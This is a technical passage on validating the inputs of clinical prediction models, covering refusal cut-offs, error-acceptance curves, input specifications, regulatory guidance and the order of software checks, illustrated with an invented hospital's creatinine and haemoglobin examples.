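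Refusals don't accumulate in this way when a single novelty score combines all the predictors. A cut-off at the 95th percentile of ordinary patients' scores refuses 5% of them, whether the model has five predictors or 50. The patients used to set the cut-off should not be the ones used to build the detector, since many detectors give their own training patients misleadingly low scores. The score must also be able to exceed the highest score in the training data. Otherwise, as Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a cut-off either refuses nobody or refuses training patients too.

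A refusal rate chosen in advance is still only a percentile rule, and it can't supply training data where there is none. If the count rule for each predictor leads to 12% refusals and the hospital will tolerate only 5%, loosening the limits only hides the shortage of data. It is better to start by dropping predictors that add little to the model, because patients will no longer be refused for out-of-range values of those predictors.

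### Unfamiliar patients and uncertain outcomes

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for withholding a prediction. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too unlike the training data. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model can't reliably determine the outcome, either because similar patients have different outcomes or because the model's form can't fit the true relation between inputs and outcome. Adding records from patients missing from the training data can fix novelty, but adding more records like the existing ones won't fix ambiguity.

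A common measure of ambiguity is entropy, which is 1 bit for a predicted risk of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. A cut-off of 0.9 bits withholds every prediction between about 32% and 68%. The prediction of 99.97% for the man on dialysis has an entropy of 0.004 bits, so it passes, although the training data include no one like him. A prediction of 50% is withheld even for a patient in the densest part of the data.

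For a model that returns a risk, refusing a patient because her outcome is ambiguous is usually a mistake. If half of the patients like her die within the year, 50% is the correct answer and her doctor may want to know it. Ambiguity is a better reason to refuse when the software has to choose between labels, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", and a label that is no better than a guess would mislead. An input check on predictor values should therefore refuse patients for novelty, meaning that they are unlike the patients in the training data. If the hospital adds a check for ambiguity, the software should record the two kinds of refusal separately, because novelty calls for more training data and ambiguity may call for another test.

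### The error-acceptance curve

Developers can see what a cut-off achieves by plotting the error rate among accepted patients against the share of patients accepted. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does this for cervical smears. It ranks test predictions by the model's confidence and recalculates the error as the accepted share grows from one prediction to all of them. The machine-learning literature calls this plot a risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share accepted, not how well the training data represent a patient. For an input check, developers rank patients by novelty score instead of confidence.

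Suppose a hospital uses its model to label patients as likely to die or to survive, and tests it on 10,000 patients held back from training. The developers rank the patients by novelty score and refuse the most unfamiliar first. The last two columns show the total harm, counting 1 for each missing prediction and either 10 or 4 for each wrong one.

| Accepted | Wrong labels among accepted | Error among accepted | Error in the group just refused | Harm, wrong = 10 | Harm, wrong = 4 |
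|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 680 | 6.8% | – | 6,800 | 2,720 |
| 9,800 | 600 | 6.1% | 40% | 6,200 | 2,600 |
| 9,500 | 540 | 5.7% | 20% | 5,900 | 2,660 |
| 9,000 | 480 | 5.3% | 12% | 5,800 | 2,920 |
| 8,000 | 400 | 5.0% | 8% | 6,000 | 3,600 |

The error among accepted patients falls slowly and gives no obvious place to stop. The error in the group just refused is more useful. If $e$ is the chance that a prediction is wrong, $C_e$ the harm of a wrong prediction and $C_r$ the harm of a missing one, showing the prediction costs $eC_e$ on average and withholding it costs $C_r$. Refusal is better when

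$$e>\frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

This is Chow's rule (1970) with the harm of a correct prediction set to zero. If a wrong prediction is 10 times as harmful as a missing one, the hospital should refuse groups with an error rate above 10% and accept 9,000 patients. If it is four times as harmful, the limit is 25% and the hospital should accept 9,800. The harm columns reach their minimum at the same two points.

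Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is unsuitable when the model's probabilities are only estimates. The problem is worse for unfamiliar patients, because a model can be most confident where it has no data. The error therefore has to be measured from observed outcomes in each group, as in the table. The harm of a missing prediction depends on what the clinician would do without it. That harm is close to zero where an experienced doctor does nearly as well unaided, so a strict cut-off does little harm there.

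A hospital that can't agree on the harms can instead limit either the refusal rate or the error rate. Hendrickx and colleagues describe both options. The hospital can set a maximum refusal rate and minimize errors, or set a maximum error rate and accept as many patients as possible. In the example, a 6% limit on the error rate among accepted patients leads to 9,500 being accepted. That limit would still let in some groups with a much higher error rate, because the many ordinary patients keep the overall rate low.

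Refusing patients at random leaves the error rate among accepted patients unchanged on average, so a flat curve means that the score is useless for this purpose. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) instead divides the errors among accepted patients by the number of all patients, including those refused. In the example, this rate falls from 6.8% to 4.8% when the hospital refuses 1,000 patients. Refusing the same number at random would also have lowered it, to 6.1%, so a fall alone does not show that the score is useful.

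Raising accuracy can mean withholding many correct predictions. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* raised accuracy from 93.3% to at least 95% by keeping only the most confident 70% of predictions. Per 1,000 patients, this withholds 300 predictions and avoids at least 32 errors, so up to 268 of the withheld predictions were correct. The area under the study's error curve was 0.0662. This area is usually defined as the average error across all shares of predictions accepted. By that definition, random refusal would give about 0.0667, so the area barely reflects the benefit at 70%.

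A detector's AUROC can't replace the accuracy curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that AUROC and the area under the accuracy curve don't always rise together, so choosing by AUROC can lead developers to pick the method with less accurate accepted predictions. Developers should also choose the cut-off on one set of patients and report the resulting error on another, because the cut-off that looks best in any one set does so partly by chance.

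### Heart valves, COVID-19 and intensive care

The most detailed evidence comes from a Dutch study, *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026), of 10,693 patients who had a new aortic valve inserted through a catheter at five hospitals. For each hospital in turn, the researchers built a logistic regression on data from the other four to predict death within 30 days, then tested it on that hospital. An autoencoder scored how unfamiliar each patient was. The cut-off was the 90th percentile of scores in the four development hospitals, so about 10% of patients in the test hospital would have scored above it if the mix of patients had been the same.

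In all five tests, predictions were markedly worse for patients above the cut-off. At one hospital, the error rose gradually with unfamiliarity and then jumped in the most unfamiliar tenth of patients, which is the pattern a cut-off works best for. That hospital had 2,005 patients, of whom 3.9% died. At that rate, a tenth of its patients would include only about eight deaths, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

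The measure of error was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). It tends to rise with the event rate even when the predicted risks are correct. A correct prediction of 3% for everyone scores 0.029, and one of 6% scores 0.056. If unfamiliar patients died more often, their higher mortality would explain part of their worse score. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the AUROCs, which don't rise automatically with mortality, also differed between the two groups.

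At two hospitals, few patients were above the cut-off, so Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest using the model as it is and withholding predictions for those few. At the other three, a substantial group was above it, and they recommend adapting the model. A model that has to refuse a large share of a hospital's patients is not suited to that hospital. One of the three used the artery in the groin for only 56% of its patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere, which may be one reason so many of them looked unfamiliar to the model.

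A Mexican study, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (the 2025 COVID-19 study), used the model's own uncertainty instead of a separate detector. It updated a neural network with successive quarters of patient data. It measured uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the results vary. The cut-off was the 95th percentile of uncertainty in each training period.

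For every combination of training and test period, the network had a higher macro-F1 on patients below the cut-off. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each outcome equal weight. Performance on these patients hardly changed over time, and the flagged patients accounted for most of the errors. The 95% applies only to the training period, so if the disease changes, far more than 5% of later patients can exceed the same cut-off. A hospital would need to know that share before relying on the method. Several uncertainty measures failed on extreme values in Ulmer and colleagues' tests, so uncertainty that identifies errors among real COVID-19 patients might still miss a creatinine value entered in the wrong unit.

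Azizmalayeri's thesis warns that poor predictions for unfamiliar patients can also distort comparisons between intensive care units, which health services make by comparing actual deaths with the number a model predicts. Suppose a unit treats 900 familiar patients with a 10% risk of death and 100 unfamiliar patients with a 20% risk, but the model predicts 10% for everyone. The model predicts 100 deaths and 110 occur, so the unit looks 10% worse than average even though its care is no worse. Excluding the 100 unfamiliar patients corrects the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, but then nobody is checking how well the unit treats them. Poor predictions of falls could affect decisions about prevention.

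All three pieces of evidence concern the quality of predictions. None measured whether patients did better when doctors received no prediction, so the harm of withholding one remains a matter of judgement.

### Which patients lose the prediction

An overall refusal rate can hide differences between groups of patients. In the earlier age example, an upper limit of 90 refuses 1.9% of all patients but 39% of those over 85. The training data include 8,000 men and 2,000 women, and the count rule sets separate upper limits of 89 for men and 78 for women. These limits refuse 2.3% of the men and 13.9% of the women, although both sexes have the same age distribution. Very ill patients are also at risk of being refused, because they have many abnormal results.

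A serious objection to input limits is that the software shows nothing for the people whom past research left out, so if the model helps everyone else, the gap in care grows. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that withholding uncertain predictions creates two tracks, with some people getting an AI-assisted decision and others an unaided one. They add that there is often no good reason to assume the unaided decision is better. Their cases are consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, and their refusals depend on the model's uncertainty, but the argument also applies to a clinic where the unaided doctor is junior or rushed.

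Showing the prediction anyway is not automatically fairer, because a prediction that is badly wrong for women of 85 does not help them. Riley and colleagues point out that misleading estimates can do net harm, for example if a patient who needs treatment isn't flagged for it.

A hospital cannot always equalise both errors and refusals across patient groups. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that if predictions are less accurate for one group, the same limit on errors leads to more refusals in that group. Equalising refusal rates would then mean accepting more errors in that group. The paper, which tested language models on exam questions, recommends monitoring the share accepted in each group as well as the error. A hospital can do the same by age band, sex, ethnicity and severity of illness, and should review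 the refusal rates before switching the check on.

The best remedy is more data from the refused patients. In the example, only about 67 of the 2,000 women are within two years of 85, and the count rule requires 139. Reaching that number by adding female inpatients of any age would take about 2,160 more records. Targeting women between 83 and 87 would take only 72, plus some for the ages between 78 and 83. The refusals show which patients to look for. Van der Plas, Meert and Davis report in *A reject option for automated sleep stage scoring* that their check, based on the local outlier factor, can help identify populations missing from the training data.

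Developers can plan for this before they collect any data. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of a breast cancer model with 920 participants, of whom about a quarter would be premenopausal. The expected average error in predicted risk was 3.2 percentage points for premenopausal women and 2.7 for postmenopausal women. That difference is modest, and the developers could reduce it by recruiting more premenopausal women.

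Until the data arrive, the hospital can show the prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues prefer this on legal grounds, because it preserves access to the prediction and is more likely to count as proportionate under the Equality Act 2010, a British law against discrimination. They are less sure that it improves decisions. People often find uncertainty hard to interpret and tend to follow a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong. A warning is therefore easiest to justify just beyond a limit, where the prediction may still be roughly right. For the man on dialysis, a yellow flag would still leave "99.97%" on the screen, although the training data do not support that number.

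### When outside evidence justifies a wider range

The strongest evidence for widening a range comes from testing the existing model on patients beyond the limit. The hospital can run the model without showing its predictions, then compare them with the outcomes. To raise the age limit from 90 to 95, it would need patients aged 91 to 95. If about 30% of them die within a year, the count rule's formula again requires 323 patients, of whom about 97 would die. The predicted risk should match the observed death rate for the group as a whole and for the higher-risk and lower-risk patients within it. A good result for the whole hospital doesn't show that the model works for patients over 90, because they contribute too little to that result.

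Published research on how risk changes with an input is weaker support for extending the range. If large studies show that risk keeps rising steadily with age after 90, a model that assumes a steady rise becomes more believable for patients over 90. But its slope may still be wrong, so the hospital should begin with a small extension and check the outcomes. Research can also count against an extension, as did the finding that dialysis patients with high creatinine had better survival.

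Good results at one hospital may not hold at another. Azizmalayeri and colleagues advise testing a model on several different groups of patients before concluding that it works outside its training data, because patients can differ from that data in different ways. Results also may not hold for patients further from the training data. A successful test on patients aged 91 to 95 supports an age limit of 95, but using the model on a 99-year-old would require separate evidence.

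## Writing the input specification that guidelines and regulators ask for

After setting the limits and cut-offs, developers record them in an input specification, which lists every predictor and the values the software may use. Programmers build the checks from it, and a hospital considering buying the model can use it to judge whether the model suits its patients. Both need more than a lower and upper limit for each predictor. Given only "creatinine 0.5 to 2.6", a programmer wouldn't know which of a patient's several results to check, and the hospital wouldn't know how many training patients had values near 2.6.

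### One row of the specification

A complete specification has one row per predictor. Here is the row for creatinine at the made-up hospital, set out vertically, with invented counts of patients and deaths.

| Entry | Serum creatinine |
|---|---|
| Definition | Creatinine in serum or plasma, LOINC code 2160-0 |
| Unit and precision | mg/dL, one decimal place; divide results in micromoles per litre by 88.4 |
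| Measurement method | Enzymatic assay, hospital laboratory |
| Time window | First result between arrival and 24 hours after admission |
| Processing | None; the model receives the measured value |
| Plausible range | 0.1 to 75 |
| Coverage range | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| Intended-use range | Below 4.0 |
| Acceptable range | 0.5 to 2.6, including both limits |
| Rule for coverage | Among training patients within 0.3 mg/dL, the death rate has a 95% margin of at most 5 percentage points |
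| Evidence at 0.5 | 1,500 patients (none below 0.5), 51 deaths, margin 0.9 points |
| Evidence at 2.6 | 250 patients, 46 deaths, margin 4.8 points |
| If missing | Withhold the prediction and request a test |
| If implausible | Withhold the prediction and ask staff to check the value and unit |
| If plausible but outside the acceptable range | Withhold the prediction and show the value and the range |
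| Version | Model 1.0, training data 1.0, date, name of the approving clinician |

LOINC, a widely used catalogue of codes for laboratory tests, has a separate code for creatinine in molar units, so specifying the code helps prevent unit errors. The measurement method matters because two types of assay can give different results for the same blood sample.

The processing entry is easy to forget. Innolitics, a consultancy for medical software companies, advises makers to define the data that the model receives after any earlier processing. Suppose a patient's creatinine is 1.0 mg/dL in the morning and 3.8 in the evening. The patient would pass the input check if the model uses the first result (1.0) or the average (2.4), but fail if it uses the latest result (3.8). Rounding can matter too, because a result of 2.64 passes if the software rounds it before the check and fails otherwise.

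Other people can use the rule and the counts to check the limit. Raising it to 2.7 would leave 187 patients within 0.3 mg/dL and a margin of about 5.6 points, so under this rule the limit has to stay at 2.6. A clinician who thinks the margin should be 3 points can see that 250 patients are too few.

Checks on combinations of inputs need their own rows. For sodium and chloride, the row would list the method (squared Mahalanobis distance), the training means and covariance matrix, the cut-off (13.8) and the share of ordinary patients expected to fail (0.1%). The specification should also state how many predictors may be missing before the software withholds the prediction.

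### Four items from the ITU

The most detailed public checklist for such a document is *Good practices for health applications of machine learning* (2022), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology. Four of the checklist's items deal directly with inputs.

Item STKH-4 calls for a specification of the input data at each interface, meaning each route by which data enter the software. Suggested details include ranges, data types, precision, the measuring device and how often data arrive. It makes sense to list the routes separately because the same predictor can need different checks on each. A creatinine result from the laboratory system arrives with a code and a unit, but one that a nurse types into a form may have neither.

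Under FNCT-5, the manufacturer decides how the system behaves when inputs don't meet the specification. These failures include values outside the range, missing, incomplete or conflicting data, wrong formats, too much data, and data in the wrong order in time. The creatinine row above doesn't yet cover all of these. For instance, it doesn't specify which result to use if the laboratory sends two different ones with the same time stamp.

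UI-1 covers what the user sees when an input fails. It lists options including a warning, an alert and a caution, but doesn't provide wording for them or specify when the software should withhold the prediction.

RSK_MGNT_4 takes the most work. It requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of bad inputs at every interface, including which inputs and combinations of inputs have an undesirable effect on the output. Its examples include typing errors, values outside the specified range, gradual changes in the data and an "unreasonable combination of data". A sodium of 146 mmol/L with a chloride of 95 mmol/L would be an unreasonable combination, although each value is within its own limits.

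For a single predictor, the assessment can be a short table. Suppose a patient's true creatinine is 1.2 mg/dL, and the made-up hospital's logistic regression predicts a 6% risk of death at that value.

| Error | Value the model receives | Predicted risk | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result missing, stored as zero | 0 | 2% | Plausible range |
| Two digits swapped | 2.1 | 13% | Nothing |
| Result from last year's admission | 2.4 | 17% | Time window |
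| Decimal point lost | 12 | 99.97% | Acceptable range |
| Micromoles per litre read as mg/dL | 106 | Over 99.99% | Plausible range |

The largest errors are the easiest to catch. The zero is more dangerous than its small effect suggests, because a risk of 2% looks reassuring and nobody is likely to question it. No limit on creatinine can catch the swapped digits, because 2.1 is an ordinary value. The manufacturer has to record swapped digits as a remaining risk or reduce that risk another way, such as by taking results straight from the laboratory system.

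The same item calls for the values that quality measures must reach to avoid unacceptable risk. A justification for the 5-point margin in the creatinine row fits naturally there. Under RSK_MGNT_15, the manufacturer then repeats the risk assessment after training the model and again before release. This is useful because the slope of the fitted model determines how much harm a wrong input can do.

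A manufacturer can satisfy the checklist with poor limits. STKH-4 mentions ranges only as an example of what to specify and doesn't require evidence for them, so "creatinine 0 to 100" would pass. The data collection items go a little further. DAT_CL-1 requires the number of patient records and a rationale for that number, and DAT_CL-6 suggests histograms and the joint distribution of the predictors. A note to DAT_CL-5 warns that the data as a whole may be unrepresentative even if every record meets the specification. None of these items connects the number of records to the limits of the range, so developers have to do that themselves.

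### The Dutch guideline and FUTURE-AI

The clearest advice to withhold predictions comes from a guideline that the Dutch health ministry commissioned for algorithms that predict a person's health. *Leidraad voor kwalitatieve diagnostische en prognostische toepassingen van AI in de zorg* (van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, 2021) strongly recommends that software validate input data automatically. Its example is software that detects inputs outside the model's domain and doesn't show the user the resulting predictions. The ministry's programme also published the guideline in English, as *Guideline for high-quality diagnostic and prognostic applications of AI in healthcare*.

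Developers can also use other parts of the Dutch guideline to write the specification. The description of the data should give units, averages, ranges and missing observations. Developers must define the intended use, including the target population and the moment of prediction, which together determine the intended-use range and the time window. If they suspect that their data don't fully represent the target population, they must document this. Van Smeden and colleagues also suggest deliberately leaving certain groups out of the data to test how predictions change.

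The guideline addresses manufacturers, but a hospital that builds its own model has to treat the manufacturer's requirements as applying to itself. The made-up hospital would therefore have to write the input specification.

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent and more international guideline, with 30 recommendations from 117 experts in 50 countries. One is to build in quality control that can identify missing or out-of-range inputs, inconsistent units and implausible outputs. This is "recommended" for research tools and "highly recommended" for tools meant for patient care. Another, on managing risk, covers incorrect input values and use on people outside the target population. Possible responses include warning the user, obtaining new input data, shutting the system down and relying on human judgement alone.

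The experts approved every recommendation with less than 5% disagreement, partly because the recommendations are general. After an early survey, the group discarded proposals that had drawn considerable negative feedback, and these were mostly for specific methods. The experts therefore broadly support checking ranges, but their recommendations include no advice on how to set them.

Such brief treatment is typical. De Hond and colleagues reviewed 72 guidance documents in 2022 and found plenty of advice on preparing data and on building and validating models, but less on software, impact studies and routine use. The review did find advice that software should detect situations beyond the model's capabilities. Its literature search ended in January 2021, before any of the three documents described here appeared. These documents fill part of the gap, but the Dutch recommendation on input validation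 is one sentence with one example, and FUTURE-AI's is part of a sentence.

### What is law and what is advice

None of these three documents is law. ITU describes its checklist as informative and says it contains no legally binding requirements. Van Smeden and colleagues describe what people in the field consider good professional practice and leave the field to decide how binding that is. They add that some of their recommendations are in effect compulsory for products sold under the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

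In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of clinical software. Its main document on AI in these devices is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers what makers should submit before selling a device and how they should manage it afterwards. The FDA published it in January 2025 as a draft, marked "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Draft – Not for Implementation".

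FDA has been slow to finalize the draft guidance. It put the final version on its lower-priority B-list for fiscal 2026. On 1 October 2026, it moved the guidance up to its top priorities for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Makers can use the draft to see what reviewers are likely to look for, but the wording may still change.

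Even final FDA guidance is advisory. The law firm Knobbe Martens, writing about the FDA's August 2025 guidance on change control plans, quotes the agency's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". In a change control plan, a maker describes future changes to an AI device and how it will assess them. A maker that expects to widen an acceptable range as more data arrive could consider including that change in its plan.

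However, advice can become binding for a particular product. The draft recommends that makers monitor input data for changes, such as a change in the patient population. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to a device already on sale, don't usually need a monitoring plan. The FDA may require one for a new type of device, or as a condition of approval for a high-risk device.

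The FDA also expects AI algorithms to be trained on data that reflect the intended-use population, according to MedTech Dive's April 2026 report on a talk by Michelle Tarver, the head of the agency's device centre. A manufacturer whose label covers creatinine up to 4.0 mg/dL, but whose training data stop at 3.0, should expect questions about the difference.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, and it divides responsibility for inputs between the maker and the hospital. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by an outside body. Three articles concern inputs:

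- Article 13 requires instructions for use, which must include specifications for the input data where appropriate.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and as much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies.
- Article 26 makes the organisation using the system responsible for input data under its control, which must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

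The creatinine row would meet much of what Article 13 requires. Article 15 doesn't mention range checks, but they are an obvious way to make software more resilient to wrong inputs. Article 26 matters most when a hospital connects the model to its own records. If hospital staff link the creatinine field to the wrong laboratory code, the hospital may have failed in its duty even if the maker's specification is good.

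Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Makers and hospitals should check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

### No official number for "enough" patients

None of these laws or guidelines sets a minimum number of training patients near a given value. The AI Act, for example, requires data to be "sufficiently representative". Van Smeden and colleagues say that a larger dataset is better in principle, but that this must be weighed against medical ethics and the duty to collect no more data than necessary. They refer developers of regression models to published formulas, including those of Riley and colleagues, and note that no equivalent existed for more complex models. Those formulas give the size of the whole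 dataset, not the number of patients needed near a limit.

A single legal minimum number of patients would be a mistake because it would be too strict for some predictions and too lax for others. The number needed depends on the event rate and on how much error clinicians can tolerate. In the earlier examples, the count rule required 139 patients for one event rate and margin of error and 1,522 for another.

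But leaving the choice to the maker makes products hard to compare. In the earlier age example, a maker that requires 30 patients within two years of the limit can accept patients up to 98, while one that requires 139 must stop at 90. Both could present their range as supported by the training data, and the more cautious product would look more limited. A hospital choosing between them should ask each maker what rule it used to set its limits and how many patients and events were near each one.

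## Building the input checks into the software

Programmers turn the specification into checks, and the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose the laboratory reports a creatinine of 88 micromoles per litre, which is 1.0 mg/dL, an ordinary value. If the software compares 88 with the plausible range of 0.1 to 75 mg/dL before converting the unit, it rejects a healthy patient's result.

This pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English, puts the checks in a safe order:

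```
for each predictor p in the specification:
    r = the patient's entry for p
    if r is empty or means "unknown":        status = MISSING;       next p
    if r is not a number:                    status = WRONG TYPE;    next p
    if r has no unit, or an unknown one:     status = WRONG UNIT;    next p
    v = r converted to the unit of p
    if r belongs to another patient:         status = WRONG PATIENT; next p
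    if r is outside the time window:         status = WRONG TIME;    next p
    if v is not in the plausible range:      status = IMPLAUSIBLE;   next p
    if v is not in the acceptable range:     status = NOT COVERED;   next p
    status = OK

if any status is neither OK nor a permitted MISSING:  withhold
if the values contradict each other:                  withhold
if the novelty score is above the cut-off:            withhold
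otherwise: impute permitted gaps, scale, run the model
```

The later checks depend on the earlier ones, because software can't compare the word "clotted" with a limit or interpret a number without its unit. The plausible range is checked before the acceptable range because the two failures call for different actions. If someone types 88 into a field for mg/dL, the value fails both checks, but the user needs to know that the unit may be wrong, not that the patient is unusual. Joint coverage is checked last for a similar reason. A sodium typed as 14 instead of 140 is 42 standard deviations below the mean, so the novelty score would make a typing error look like a very unusual patient.

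The program stops checking a predictor after its first failure but still checks the other predictors, so staff can correct all the failed inputs at once. "Withhold" stands for whatever the hospital has decided to do after a failure, which could instead be to show a warning.

### Following one patient through the checks

Suppose the made-up hospital's model uses age, creatinine, sodium and chloride. A 72-year-old woman arrives at 9:00, and a nurse takes her blood at 10:10. The laboratory reports creatinine of 88 micromoles per litre, sodium of 146 mmol/L and chloride of 95 mmol/L.

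| Check | What the software finds | A fault this check would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Value present | All four values are there | Chloride entered as "N/A" |
| Right type | All four are numbers | "Clotted" in place of a result |
| Right unit | Creatinine converts to 1.0 mg/dL | A result without a unit |
| Right patient and time | Her samples, taken 70 minutes after arrival | A creatinine from last year's admission |
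| Plausible range | All values are possible | Sodium of 14 |
| Acceptable range | All values are within their limits | Creatinine of 12 mg/dL |
| Consistency | Her age fits an adult admission | Age 50, admission type "newborn" |
| Joint coverage | Squared distance 40, cut-off 13.8 | This combination of sodium and chloride |

The software withholds the prediction at the last check because the training data include practically nobody with this combination of measurements. The measurements may all be correct, since dehydration after prolonged vomiting can raise sodium and lower chloride.

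### Where each check belongs

A value can change several times on its way from the bedside to the model, and a check in the wrong place can miss a fault. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual route. A new laboratory result or a timer triggers a prediction. The record system collects the patient's data, typically with the same queries that produced the training data, and sends them to a prediction service. The service prepares the data, runs the model and returns the result.

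The data entry form is the best place to catch typing errors, because the person who made the error can correct it immediately. However, Albu and colleagues note that some record systems block a body temperature above 45 °C while others accept any number. The prediction service therefore has to repeat the type and plausibility checks.

The software should check the unit, patient and time when it reads the record, because later steps may receive only the number. When it links data from two systems, it can confirm that the dates of birth match. Times are harder to check. A nurse may finish a task at 9:12 and record it at 11:31, while the system stores the scheduled time of 8:00. A blood test has both a sample time, which shows when the result described the patient, and a result time, which shows when the model could first have used it. The specification should state which of the two the time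 window uses.

The software has to check each reading against the plausible range before averaging. If a patient has 23 heart rate readings of 80 and one mistyped as 800, the average is 110, which looks ordinary. The acceptable range and joint coverage apply to the numbers the model uses, so those checks come after unit conversion and averaging but before imputation and scaling.

Scaling can hide an extreme value. One common method maps the training range onto 0 to 1, and some programs then cut off anything beyond those limits, which clamps the value unintentionally. With a training range of 0.5 to 3.0 mg/dL, a creatinine of 12 becomes 1, the same as a creatinine of 3.0. Another mistake is to subtract the average of the current group of patients instead of the training average. On a dialysis ward with an average creatinine of 10 mg/dL, a patient with a creatinine of 10 then gets a scaled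 value of zero, so the model treats them as an average inpatient.

### How imputation can hide a rejected value

Suppose the software first deletes any creatinine outside the acceptable range, then fills in missing values with the training average of 1.1 mg/dL, and then runs its final range check. The man on dialysis has a creatinine of 12. The software deletes it and fills in 1.1, which passes the final check, and returns a risk of 5%. Without the checks, it would have returned 99.97%. The training data support neither number, but the 5% is less likely to raise suspicion.

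Albu and colleagues recommend that developers set implausible values to missing and impute them later. They warn that filling in the overall average may be as wrong as the original error, and prefer an imputation model that uses related predictors, such as a newborn's weight and age to estimate length. This advice suits errors, where the true value is unknown, but not values that are plausible but not covered, because those are probably correct. The status labels in the pseudocode distinguish the two cases, and only a value marked MISSING can reach the imputation step.

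Text in a number field can cause the same problem. If a patient's level of D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, is too high for the instrument to measure, the laboratory may report it as "> 7650". A program that accepts only numbers could turn this into a missing value, and imputation would then replace a very high result with an average one. Albu and colleagues recommend dropping the ">" and keeping 7650 as a number.

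Even for values that really are missing, imputation is only safe if the developers planned for it. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, simulated 600 scenarios with two predictors, one of which had 10%, 20% or 50% of its values missing. They recommend different approaches depending on what the software will do with an incomplete record:

- If the software will accept it, developers should handle missing values in the same way during development, validation and use.
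- If the software will refuse it, they should develop and validate the model on complete data or with multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with values drawn from a statistical model. That statistical model should include the outcome, which developers know for past patients but nobody knows for a new one.

Many developers validate a model with multiple imputation, then deploy it in software that replaces missing values with averages. In the simulations, this combination gave misleading estimates of performance. Tsvetanova and colleagues cite QRISK, a British calculator for the risk of heart attack and stroke, as an example of a mismatch. Its developers built it for complete records, but the version in use fills gaps with average or most common values. Ideally, there would be a separate model for incomplete records. For such models, Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend either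 estimating each missing value from the patient's other values or fitting a separate model for each pattern of missing predictors. A hospital can use either method without the original training data.

When the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, no method of filling gaps in the validation data, including multiple imputation, gave an unbiased estimate of the model's performance on complete records. A range check that deletes extreme values creates this kind of gap, which is another reason to keep rejected values separate from missing ones.

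### Two unit errors

Range checks catch nearly every creatinine unit error because values in the two units differ so much. The 88 typed into a field for mg/dL is above the plausible limit. Even a 3 would fall outside the acceptable range, and real results in micromoles are almost never that low.

Unit errors are much harder to catch for haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells. One mmol/L equals about 1.61 g/dL, so a result of 8.7 mmol/L is 14.0 g/dL, which is normal. If the software reads the 8.7 as g/dL, the patient appears to have anaemia, which Acute Care Testing, a website about blood tests, defines as a level below 13.5 g/dL for men and 11.5 g/dL for women. With an acceptable range of, say, 6 to 18 g/dL, the wrong value passes the check and the patient gets a wrong prediction. An anaemic patient whose true level is 8.7 g/dL has a result of 5.4 mmol/L, which fails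 the check when the software reads it as g/dL, so that patient gets no prediction.

The unit check is the main protection against errors of this size. The software should read the unit along with the number and reject a result that has no unit, even if the number looks reasonable. Tighter limits are not a good solution because, with an upper limit of 18 g/dL, the lower limit would have to be about 11.2 g/dL to catch every such error, which would exclude most patients with anaemia.

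If the unit label is wrong, other data can reveal the error. Haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume made up of red cells, is normally about three times the haemoglobin in g/dL, so a haematocrit of 42% fits a haemoglobin of 14.0 g/dL but not 8.7 g/dL. Albu and colleagues also suggest checking averages over time for past changes of unit. If a laboratory switched from g/dL to mmol/L, its average haemoglobin would suddenly drop from 13 to about 8.

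Comparing a result with the patient's earlier ones can catch errors unrelated to units of measurement. In a report for SHOT, the UK scheme for reporting transfusion errors, Booth, Bolton-Maggs and Rosa counted 50 avoidable transfusions in 2025 that were based on inaccurate results. One patient's haemoglobin came back as 6.7 g/dL, and a doctor authorised two units of blood. An hour later another test gave 9.6, close to the patient's usual level, but nobody acted on it until a nurse noticed the difference during the second unit. A repeat test gave 11.0. Someone had taken the first sample from an arm receiving intravenous fluid, which diluted the blood.

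A haemoglobin range of 6 to 18 g/dL would have accepted the 6.7 result. Four of the 50 cases involved old results, which a time check could catch. In three others, a tube contained the wrong patient's blood. Software can't detect this by checking the name on the label, but a large change from earlier results might indicate it. The software should then request a repeat test instead of treating the result as an error, because a bleeding patient's haemoglobin can fall that fast.

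### The QRISK2 fault and two screening errors

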